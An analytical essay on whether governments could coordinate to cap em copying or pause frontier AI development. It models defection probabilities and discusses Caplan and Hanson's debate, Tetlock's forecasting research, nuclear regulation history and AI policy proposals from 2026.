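The result depends heavily on the assumption that each government decides independently whether to defect. Suppose instead that all 20 would keep the cap unless a discovery made ems far more profitable, and that such a discovery has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year. The chance of no defection over 50 years is then about 61 percent (0.99^50), but if the discovery came, all 20 would defect together and nobody would be left to enforce the cap. Real governments fall somewhere between full independence and acting as one. If the 20 acted as five independent blocs, the chance of no defection would be about 8 percent.

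Caplan uses the same kind of arithmetic against Hanson in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property. Ems live so fast that this adds up to about 40 percent in a human year, which implies roughly a hundred generations in that time. But if ems who respect property raise successors who do the same, the generations aren't independent and the risk grows more slowly.

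Enforcement matters as much as independence. If the others reverse 95 percent of independent defections, each actor's yearly chance of a lasting defection falls from 1 percent to 0.05 percent. The chance that no defection lasts is then 0.9995^1,000, again about 61 percent. Reversing 99 percent would raise that chance to 90 percent. There would still be about ten attempts in 50 years, so someone who counted violations might think the agreement had failed while it was holding. Good enforcement would probably also discourage some attempts.

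Hanson's em era lasts only a year or two, much less than fifty years. Over two years, 20 independent actors have a 67 percent chance of no defection even without enforcement. But a cap would slow the growth that makes the era so short, so the cap would have to hold for much longer than two years.

### How much time the others have

Reversing a defection is possible only while the others are stronger. If the defector starts with a share s of world output and grows at a yearly rate g, while the rest grow at r, the time until it matches all of them together is:

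t = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + r))

The table gives the result for a country with 1 percent of world output and for one with 15 percent, roughly the share of China or the United States. In both cases, the rest of the world grows at 3 percent a year.

| Defector's growth | Starting from 1% | Starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | 7 months | 2.5 months |
| 30% a year | 20 years | 7 years |
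| 6% a year | 160 years | 60 years |
| 5% a year | 240 years | 90 years |

At 5 percent annual growth, a small defector's gains compound every year, but over 240 years wars, inventions and changes of government will probably matter more. At 30 percent, the others have time to debate a response, impose sanctions and see whether they work, because after ten years their combined economy is still about ten times as large as the defector's.

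Monthly doubling leaves much less time to respond. After three months, the small defector's economy has grown eightfold, and the rest of the world's economy is still about 12 times as large. A coalition that was already watching could act in that time, though it might hesitate if the defector had nuclear weapons. A coalition that first had to negotiate a treaty would probably be too late.

The small defector would also have to multiply its output about a hundredfold in seven months, and would need enough computers, power stations and raw materials to do so. If it imports any of these, an embargo would slow it down. Hanson's growth rate describes a whole em economy, and a single country cut off from its suppliers might grow much more slowly.

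One defector is therefore enough only under fairly demanding conditions. It must be able and willing to adopt the practice, and must still profit after penalties. Its lead must grow faster than the others can detect the defection and agree on a response. The others must also be unable to contain it through force, embargo, or protection at their own borders.

### Caplan and Hanson on zoning

In June 2016, Caplan and Hanson argued over most of these conditions without using the term "weakest link". They mainly disagreed about whether an em economy would double every month.

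Hanson gave two reasons for the estimate. First, special 3D printers can already print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half could be made as quickly, a printer could reproduce itself in a week. If that half took ten times as long, the printer would need about five weeks. Second, if the next era speeds up growth by about as much as farming and industry did, the economy will double every week to every month.

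Caplan replied that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks, and that zoning alone might block such growth. He expected Hanson to say that the em economy would start wherever the rules were most favourable, but wrote that even the most permissive places on earth regulate heavily, especially when a technology threatens people in power. Resources and suitable sites would also run short, and humans, working at human speed, would have to do any essential task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

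In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that someone could have made the same case against the rise of farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He granted that regulation would delay the em economy too, and said his book was mainly about what happens after the obstacles are gone. He then asked whether Caplan really thought they could never be removed, even when removing them "might quickly allow a city or nation to dominate the world".

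According to the weakest-link argument, zoning blocks the growth only if every capable city keeps it, and the prospect of world domination gives one of them a strong reason to stop. But the strength of that incentive depends on the growth rate, which Caplan and Hanson dispute. If Caplan is right that growth could at most double, from 3 to 6 percent, a country with 1 percent of world output would need 160 years to match the rest of the world, and few mayors would rewrite the zoning code for so distant a gain. If Hanson is right, the gain would be enormous, but every other government would also have a very strong reason to intervene before one city dominates them.

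In his rejoinder, Caplan said that monthly doubling would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. The arithmetic supports him, because an economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. A power station that waited a year for a permit would have been designed for an economy a tiny fraction of the size. He gave ems a 1 percent chance of arriving within a century, and thought that even if they did, one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling. He also predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would agree with him, though he hadn't polled them.

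Hanson and Caplan then argued about how to judge the book. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asked critics to judge whether his forecasts followed from his premises by standard academic theories, not how likely the premises were. Caplan answered that one couldn't even begin to apply those theories, because everything depended on whom people chose to copy. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan went through five randomly chosen pages and judged them about 80 percent wrong. He accepted one statement that an em economy would grow "much faster" than ours, but took this to mean a few extra percentage points a year. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted only 63 percent as wrong by Caplan's own standards, and added that growth rates had already jumped more than fiftyfold twice.

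They also disagreed about slavery. Caplan expected people to copy the most docile workers, own the copies, and motivate them with threats, since ems couldn't quit. He cited Soviet nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and delivered a bomb quickly. Hanson replied that slavery has been uncommon even where competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. If Caplan is right, one country that allowed people to own ems could outproduce all those that freed them, so abolition would need worldwide enforcement. A country would lose little by freeing its ems if Hanson is right, and one that kept them as slaves would have no advantage that pushed others to do the same.

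Hanson's remark that the book begins after the obstacles fall is a fair defence of a conditional forecast, but only his historical argument bears on whether they will fall. That argument gives some reason to think they eventually would, though governments could have time to agree on a cap first.

### Stopping invention and stopping copying

Caplan assumed that even the most permissive countries would regulate. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that a permissive country might not matter much anyway, although the usual fear is that researchers would move to wherever the rules were loosest. He was replying to writers such as Matthew Barnett, who thought an indefinite pause in AI development would eventually fail without a worldwide police state.

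Heninger says most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. Such clusters are hard to build and need educated people, capital, the rule of law, a chance of profit and a culture that encourages new ideas. If regulation destroys one, the work typically doesn't just move to another country. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, lost much of its research community after antitrust law broke up its parent company in 1982, and Heninger thinks the world may have missed some inventions as a result. Countries that ignore international rules also tend to be poor at attracting inventors.

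Copying a technology is easier than inventing it because the design exists, people know it works, and the benefits are clear. Heninger concludes that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation.

This reduces the number of actors in the earlier calculation. If only three clusters could invent ems, and each had an independent 1 percent chance a year of defying a ban on the research, the chance that none would defy it in 50 years would be about 22 percent. That is still low, but thousands of times higher than with 20 actors. Once ems exist, the number of possible defectors would rise sharply, because a stolen em file and some hardware could be enough to start making copies.

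Heninger's argument gives a reason to doubt that ems will arrive if governments oppose them, but much less reason to expect a cap on copying to hold afterwards. It therefore applies mostly to the stage before Hanson's forecast. *The Age of Em* starts with ems already in use, when the easier restraint, preventing their arrival, has failed or nobody has tried it.

Heninger grants that AI may differ from other technologies. Researchers can work on it remotely, people can send finished systems anywhere as software, and simple economic models imply large gains for whoever adopts it. But he doubts that policymakers will be sure of those gains, since every new technology comes with similar promises. A government will defect only if it expects to gain, and before the technology exists it can base that expectation only on forecasts.

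### AI at the end of 2026

The states and companies already competing over AI might restrain themselves, and fairly few of them could yet defect at the frontier. Heninger notes that only one or a few companies can do cutting-edge work at several stages of the supply chain, and that leading models need a lot of computing power, which is expensive and easy to track. Regulators can therefore inspect chips and data centres without reading every program.

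Falling costs make this harder. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Its example is the price of answering a science question, so the figure mostly concerns the cost of running models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold. At that rate, a training run that costs $600 million in computing today would cost about $17 million in two years. Heninger expects such gains to slow during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere.

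If the number of actors able to defect grows each year, the chance that none does falls faster than under the earlier formula. With five such actors, each with a 1 percent risk of defecting per year, the chance of no defection in five years is 78 percent if their number stays constant and 21 percent if it doubles every year.

Developers can also catch up by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web reported in September 2026, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, that American security agencies had accused six companies of doing this on an industrial scale. How much it helps is uncertain. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said distillation was Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among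 several.

A developer that depends on copying can follow a leader more easily than it can overtake one. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The follower's progress has two sources:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, which includes any knowledge that passes from leader to follower. It closes a share δ of the gap each month, about 11 percent in Gan's example. The follower in that example starts six months behind, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap shrinks, so catching up takes 12 months. A leader that pauses alone can therefore stay ahead for longer than its six-month lead suggests, but not indefinitely.

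Gan then asks how long the United States and China, or any similar pair, could keep a joint pause. Both would benefit from lower risk and lower development costs, but each would be tempted to advance in secret. They can deter this with monitoring if it costs no more than either gains from the agreement. But computing power keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's example, it doubles every six months, which cuts the time a follower's secret programme would need to reach the frozen frontier from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Once that time drops below about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter secret development costs more than the agreement is worth.

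That happens 18.9 months into the pause. Verified safety research by both sides extends the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start. These figures are illustrations based on assumed payoffs, but the trend matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040, about three times as long as Gan's basic limit.

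The model also suggests that the chance of defection from a monitored agreement between two powers changes over time, rather than staying fixed at 1 percent a year. A government that expects its rival to notice and respond in time has little reason to cheat. As the time to respond shrinks, cheating becomes more attractive, so an agreement might hold perfectly for a year and a half and then fail.

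*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic because AI development happens in software, training runs can be covert and each side has an overwhelming incentive to defect first. Plan A tries to get around the software problem by counting chips and allowing training only in audited data centres. That could work while frontier training needs large facilities, but would work less well if it came to need less computing power.

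The incentive to defect depends on how dangerous AI is to whoever builds it. In Gan's main example, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and Gan also considers 25 percent. A government that believed either number would be more like Hirshleifer's islanders, who could drown along with their neighbours if they neglected their own dykes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) accordingly argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. A government that thought the risk was 1 percent would see something closer to em copying, with a large private gain and a small danger. Governments that fully agreed about verification could therefore still disagree about whether defecting was worthwhile.

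Existing commitments provide little evidence about any of this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Audits might make later limits easier to enforce, but these steps don't require a company to give up a more capable model or stop racing its competitors.

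The statements by the United States and China are vaguer. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, and China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. The US Treasury Secretary also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement included it. Without agreed limits or inspections, neither side could show that the other had defected, so the absence of known violations is almost no evidence of compliance.

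Proposals to pace development come closer to real restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

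Both proposals would bind competitors as well as the companies making them. Executives might want this because they think whoever slows down alone will fall behind, or because they want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

In Gan's example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, so a single 90-day wait would use about a quarter of that time. The leading country's government could impose one wait on its own companies without losing the lead, even if the other country refused to join. Repeated waits would be riskier unless the leader regained ground between them, and a pause of several years would need the other country's agreement.

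## Do forecasters underrate regulation?

Hanson answered Caplan's objection about zoning by saying that people eventually overcome obstacles to growth. One reply is that technology forecasters usually think this and are often wrong. On this view, they expect too much change because they underrate status-quo inertia, the tendency of existing arrangements to last longer than people expect. By analogy, they presumably also underrate regulation, since it slows change too, and anyone who assumes that ems will escape regulation is making the same mistake.

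A weakness of the analogy is that a cap on em copying would be a new law, and someone who believes in inertia should doubt that legislatures will pass new laws. The reply works only if what persists is a habit of restricting alarming technologies. Even good evidence that forecasters expect too much change would therefore not show that they expect too little regulation.

### The record on predicting change

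The best-known evidence on the general claim comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over 20 years, Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, according to the Journal of Accountancy. LeCompte reports in a chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, that these experts overestimated the probability of change and underestimated that of the status quo. Specialists made this error more than well-informed people from other fields, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, made it most.

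*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, reports that simple rules that extrapolated from the history of each case beat the experts. The best statistical models explained 47 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the best humans struggled to explain more than 20 percent. But rules that just matched the frequency of outcomes in recent history did worse than both the experts and random guessing.

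The way Tetlock asked his questions also affects how much change people seem to expect. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of whether a country's defence spending, as a share of its budget, will rise, fall or stay about the same over ten years. Two of the three answers are changes, so a person who knows nothing and treats the answers as equally likely gives change a 67 percent chance. If spending stays about the same half the time, that person overpredicts change by 17 points without holding any view about inertia. The size of the error also depends on how large a movement still counts as "about the same". Collins mentions in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Caplan thinks Tetlock gave the experts a harder time than they deserved.

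Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project used mostly shorter-term questions. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One question asked whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011, which it did not. On yes-or-no questions that stayed open for up to six months, the status quo changed about 19 percent of the time.

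Thirty days before the outcome, untrained volunteers working alone had an average squared error of about 0.21. Someone who ruled out change on every question would have done slightly better, scoring about 0.19. A statistical model of the forecasts implies that these volunteers gave change an average probability of about 38 percent, twice its actual frequency. Random error accounts for part of the gap. Someone who should say 5 percent has much more room to err upwards than downwards, so careless forecasts of rare events are too high on average. With random error but no systematic lean towards change, the average would have been about 26 percent.

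The most accurate volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, showed almost no tendency to overpredict change. In the same model, the average probability they gave to change was about 21 percent, on questions where change happened about 20 percent of the time. So overpredicting change is common, but good forecasters can avoid it.

These figures don't measure how often the world changes, because people write tournament questions about changes that seem possible. Nobody asks whether Portugal will invade Spain next month, and adding a thousand questions like that would push the measured frequency of change close to zero. Volunteers may also guess that a question exists because somebody has a reason to expect the change, which would raise their forecasts.

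### Inertia over decades

Models of the long-term future cover decades or centuries, so a tournament on events a few months away may be a poor guide to them. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues were able to score some 25-year forecasts in 2022. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change.

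Over 25 years, the forecasters overestimated nuclear proliferation by about 6 percentage points and underestimated border changes by about 3, though the second error is small enough that it may be chance. These errors are much less one-sided than the tournament results. The forecasters were also more accurate than a rule that always predicts no change. Their average squared error over 25 years was 0.07 on proliferation and 0.15 on borders, compared with 0.12 and 0.23 for the rule.

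Tetlock and colleagues point out serious limits to this evidence. The samples were small, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They had to choose among multiples of 10 percent, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The selection of questions also matters. Tetlock wanted events that were uncommon but not absurd, so he left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji. Five of the 42 proliferation questions (12 percent) ended in a change, but those five concern only India, Pakistan and North Korea, which make up 1.5 percent of about 200 countries.

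Inertia also weakens as the period gets longer. Of the 40 borders in the study, 10 percent changed within 5 years and 23 percent within 25. If the 25-year rate continued for a century, about 64 percent would change. These borders already looked unstable, but an arrangement that is very likely to last until next year may still be unlikely to last a hundred years.

People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up. A constant 10 percent chance every five years becomes 41 percent over 25 years, but most forecasters in the study who began with 10 percent or more raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk would imply. So someone who expects too much change by next spring might expect too little by the end of the century. The appeal to inertia would then fail where it matters most for models of the long-term future.

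Published forecasts probably exaggerate change more than private ones. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says a television producer can choose between an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who sees forces on both sides and expects things to stay as they are. The first expert makes better television. Vivid scenarios can also mislead people directly. According to LeCompte, Tetlock found that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially if it involved change, and that more detail made the problem worse. Readers should probably discount for this in both *The Age of Em* and detailed accounts of a coming world state.

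### Nuclear power by the year 2000

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. Heninger notes in his essay for AI Impacts that this was already lower than its previous projections. The share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. Marvel and May cite a larger miss in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, an official US forecast of 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, when the country had 98. The forecasters expected almost 700 gigawatts of growth in the 1990s alone, but capacity fell slightly in that decade.

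Heninger blames regulation for the decline in American reactor construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created in the mid-1970s, kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense. No American reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. He thinks American rules also held back research abroad, since countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970.

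But forecasters were wrong about more than regulation. Marvel and May show several models from the early 1970s that all greatly overestimated how much energy Americans would use in 2000. The modellers had extrapolated from years of cheap oil and did not foresee the price shocks of the 1970s or the efficiency measures that followed. The only forecast that came close was meant to show that the country could run on renewable energy.

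Lower demand can reduce nuclear power's share of electricity as well as the number of reactors. Suppose existing coal, gas and hydroelectric plants supply 88 units of electricity, and utilities build reactors to meet any demand above that. If demand reaches 200 units, as forecast, reactors supply 112, or 56 percent. If it reaches only 110, they supply 22, or 20 percent. In this invented case, slower growth in demand explains the entire shortfall, and regulation plays no part.

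Cost is harder still to separate from regulation. A rule that requires another safety system makes a reactor more expensive, so a utility that cancels an order because of cost may be responding to the rule. But construction can also become more expensive for reasons unrelated to regulation. To measure the effect of regulation, we would need to know what reactors would have cost under the rules of 1973, and how many reactors utilities would have ordered at that price given actual demand. People who disagree about that hypothetical cost will disagree about how much of the forecast error to attribute to regulators.

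The forecast came from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had the job of promoting nuclear power. Marvel and May note that some forecasts are made to serve a political purpose, such as justifying new power stations. The Commission's optimism is therefore weak evidence of what disinterested forecasters would have said. The nuclear case shows that regulation can help make a confident technological forecast badly wrong, but not how much of the error was due to regulation or whether such errors are typical.

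### Technologies that people gave up

Heninger's main point is that regulation almost stopped the United States from building nuclear reactors for 45 years without any wider upheaval, while other industries carried on. Someone told in 1978 that this would happen might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. He thinks people make the same mistake when they assume that only a catastrophe or a tyranny could stop progress in AI.

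Heninger lists other technologies that people could have pursued but mostly didn't. The table compares some of his cases with em copying.

| Technology | What held it back | Difference from em copying |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as cooling the planet on purpose | Opposition from scientists and activists, without an explicit ban | Offers little private profit |
| Trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines | Medical regulation | Slower trials still produce vaccines |
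| Biological weapons | Treaties and a strong taboo | Bring no income |
| Genetic modification of humans | Strong disapproval; China arrested the one researcher who did it | Benefits take a generation to appear |
| China's ocean-going fleets in the early 1400s | One government's decision | No rival was ready to replace them |

In most of these cases, those who gave up the technology lost little, or its benefits were distant or uncertain, whereas copying ems would offer large and almost immediate profits. The regulation of biological weapons is also a doubtful success, because the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing them and then kept developing them.

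Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, cautions that effective bans on frightening technologies do not happen by default and that the ones that work result from "a concerted effort". Most technologies never face a ban. Yet he concludes that it is normal for regulation to stop progress in a field that sounds dangerous. Both claims can be true if societies often make such an effort. But Hanson's forecast describes what happens if nobody makes a special effort, and Heninger says that somebody did in his cases. They give a reason to think that Hanson's condition may not hold, but they are not evidence against his forecast of what happens if it does.

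A list of successful restraints also can't show that forecasters underrate regulation. Suppose regulators stop 10 of 100 new technologies, and forecasters predict that they will stop 10 but get only three right. The forecasters have missed seven real restraints and wrongly predicted seven others. A historian who collects surprises like nuclear power will find the seven they missed and conclude that forecasters underrate regulation, even though they predicted the right number. The seven false alarms are harder to find, because once a technology is ordinary, nobody has a reason to look up the old prediction that governments would ban it.

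A fair test would start with a complete set of old forecasts. Open Philanthropy looked for good evaluations of long-range forecasts but found it could learn little from the existing ones. Many forecasts were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison, so it couldn't tell how hard the forecasts had been to get right. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of more than 400 forecasts, but the study's design also had problems. For example, researchers marked a 1975 forecast about space antennas as wrong because the predicted arrangement had already existed for 13 years. These studies can't settle how accurate long-range forecasts are in general, so they can't show whether forecasters underrate regulation.

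The proliferation forecasts in Tetlock and colleagues come closer to testing whether forecasters underrate regulation. Treaties and sanctions are meant to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the forecasters overestimated how many would declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, as one would expect if they underrated restraint. But a country may also forgo the bomb because an ally protects it or because the bomb costs too much. The error was only 6 points, and specialists made a smaller one than generalists. Tetlock's original project included questions about carbon dioxide emissions and whether states would ratify the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit them. Several hundred questions of that kind, covering many industries, would be a much better test.

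Forecasters might also be bad at predicting regulation without leaning either way. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post that describes its conclusions as impressions, says past futurists had a fairly good sense of what would be technically possible but were often too early and showed little ability to foresee social consequences. One commenter argues that political and legislative changes are unpredictable, and that we might easily have ended up with loosely regulated medicine and a banned internet. If so, forecasters should be less confident about how governments will treat ems, but they have no reason to expect more regulation than they do now.

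### Power stations or arms control?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that nuclear power is the wrong precedent. They examine whether AI that can replace most human labour would bring "explosive" growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak in one year. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth this century. They write about AI rather than ems, but both would let an economy add workers as fast as it can build machines.

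Forecasters take regulation seriously. Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or interpret copyright law so strictly that developers lose much of their data. A visible accident could frighten the public into demanding such measures. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, counts regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth.

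However, Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the restrictions would last, mainly because countries would have so much to gain from AI. Countries that restricted nuclear power could still make electricity from coal or gas. AI that replaces human workers could multiply output many times over and might give whoever has it an overwhelming military advantage. They therefore expect its regulation to look more like nuclear arms control, where governments coordinate but have not prevented the weapons from spreading.

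Evading the rules would also become easier as algorithms improve. For example, a law that covered only training runs above 10^27 operations would in time miss systems as capable as those it was meant to cover. The human brain shows that human-level performance needs no more energy than a person uses. Erdil and Besiroglu say that if AI ever became that efficient, enforcement would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

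Their historical example is England during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of important machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, workers left, and the government eventually gave up and repealed the laws. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but is "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

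The English case supports a weaker conclusion. England wanted to use textile machinery itself while keeping it from its rivals, which is competition rather than restraint. The receiving countries wanted the machines and had no reason to help enforce the ban. England's failure shows that a leader has trouble keeping a profitable technology to itself, which makes it likely that many countries would soon be able to copy ems. A cap that all of them had agreed to would face a different problem, and the English case doesn't include one.

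Arms control is a better analogy, though Heninger calls the evidence mixed. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. Whether that counts as success depends on how much harm each additional country with the technology can do. The nuclear powers have not forced every other country to acquire the bomb, but ten countries that copied ems freely might force the rest to follow if they could grow as fast as Hanson expects and the others failed to contain them. What the analogy shows about regulation therefore depends largely on how far one accepts the weakest-link argument.

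Erdil and Besiroglu also place the burden of proof on those who expect regulation to work. They find no "compelling reason to be confident" that rules would hold growth near its historical rate for several decades, and no good evidence that anyone could have held back earlier revolutions in production. But they concede that the record is sparse, because few technologies have ever promised to raise output tenfold. A lack of evidence that governments can restrain such technologies is weak evidence that they can't, especially if hardly any government tried. The argument depends mainly on incentives, which are a good reason to expect strong pressure against a cap on growth but don't show that the pressure will succeed.

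### What ordinary rules could do

Regulation could slow growth considerably without stopping AI, as one of the formulas in Erdil and Besiroglu shows. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can't cheaply take over, and let ρ measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI can do unlimited amounts of all the other tasks, total output rises by a factor of:

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

When ρ is below zero, tasks are poor substitutes for one another. With ρ = −1, which is within the range they consider plausible, the formula becomes 1/f². Output then rises 100-fold if 10 percent of tasks still need humans, and 16-fold if 25 percent do.

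A law that reserves tasks for humans works the same way as a technical limit. Suppose existing rules about who may prescribe drugs, judge a case or sign off on a bridge, together with new ones like them, cover a quarter of all tasks. If output then rises 16-fold over ten years, it grows about 32 percent a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth. If the same rise takes 20 years, growth is about 15 percent a year, well below the threshold but still several times today's rate. A quarter of all tasks is a lot to reserve, and the formula leaves out AI's contribution to research, which might speed up growth again. Still, familiar kinds of rules could slow growth substantially without banning anything outright.

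Regulation can slow growth, but it might not change the forecast for em wages much. If the law kept a quarter of tasks for biological humans, ems would still compete freely for the other three quarters, and copying would drive wages there towards the cost of hardware.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) uses the argument from inertia against Erdil and Besiroglu. It argues that present institutions couldn't handle growth of 30 percent a year, so anyone who expects growth to overcome regulation is also predicting huge violations of property rights and a change of political regime. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year. The paper replies that China was catching up from a much lower base, which is easier than accelerating an economy already at the frontier.

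Hanson may find this objection harder to answer than Erdil and Besiroglu would, because his forecast needs property rights to last. The legal system that protects an investor's claim to dividends also gives existing owners the right to object to a new factory next door, so he has to explain why the first right would survive and the second wouldn't.

Institutions have changed before when growth accelerated, and people in 1750 would also have been right to say that theirs couldn't cope with an industrial economy. Inertia can therefore make the change slower and rougher without preventing it.

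### Which status quo?

An appeal to the status quo is ambiguous, because states compete with one another but regulate heavily at home. No global authority can stop a country from adopting a profitable technology, but most countries license doctors, inspect factories and limit immigration. If all of this continues, forecasters can cite the lack of a world government to justify assuming competition, or national regulators to justify assuming coordination.

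It is no clearer for ems. Even if no legislature acts when ems arrive, their wages would depend on which existing laws the courts apply. If courts treat an em as software, its owner may copy it freely, as Hanson assumes. If courts treat it as an employee, minimum-wage laws apply. At $10 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, its employer would have to pay it at least $20,000, a hundred times the $200 that an em lawyer costs in the earlier example. Employers would then hire far fewer ems than they would at $200, unless they could move the work to a country with no such law. An em transmitted from abroad might also count as an immigrant and need a visa.

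A forecaster also has to choose whether to assume that regulation will stay at its present level or keep moving in its present direction. If nuclear regulation has tightened for decades, "more of the same" could mean that it stays as strict as it is now or that it gets stricter. The rules that beat Tetlock's experts extrapolated each case from its own past, so they predicted change where that past contained a trend. Forecasts based on the number of states involved the same choice between level and trend.

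Comparing only two regimes also hides a common outcome, in which countries adopt similar rules without any agreement to do so. Heninger's cases include several examples. Genetic modification of humans has stayed rare without a world government, and American nuclear rules seem to have affected research in countries that had never accepted them. Hanson's worry about a converging global elite concerns this kind of restraint. Such restraint is a form of coordination, but forecasters may think of coordination only as treaties and world governments, consider those unlikely, and assign all the remaining probability to competition.

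Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to a treaty or a world authority that caps em copying, 30 percent to separate national caps that have much the same effect, and 60 percent to free copying. Use the earlier figures for subsistence wages, 0.7 under competition and 0.1 under coordination. If the forecaster overlooks the national caps and treats everything except a treaty or authority as competition, the chance of subsistence wages is:

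0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

Counting the national caps as coordination lowers it to 46 percent. That is probably too low, since a country can drop its own rule without breaking a promise to anyone, and separate caps may therefore fail more often than a treaty would. If subsistence wages have a 30 percent chance under national caps, the total is:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52

All three calculations use the same forecaster's view of world government. Their answers differ by up to 18 points only because they treat ordinary national regulation differently. Such regulation is the part of the status quo that is easiest to forget when choosing between competition and coordination.

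## Which regime is harder to leave?

A forecaster who knows how governments treat em copying in a given year still has to ask how long that treatment will last. If states have agreed on a cap that has a constant 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, the cap has about a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 years and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years. The 1 percent rate and all the others below are illustrations, since nobody has measured such a rate.

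| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

On these figures, Heninger and Hanson can both be right. Heninger thinks ordinary regulation could hold a technology back for a century, and if the risk of that regulation ending is 0.5 percent a year, it probably would. Hanson's chapter on space colonists is about a time a million years away, and over that span even a 0.01 percent annual risk leaves practically no chance that regulation would last. Coordination can therefore be the better baseline for 2126 and competition for the far future. This long-run argument for competition gives little support to the low wages predicted in *The Age of Em*, because ems might arrive within about a century.

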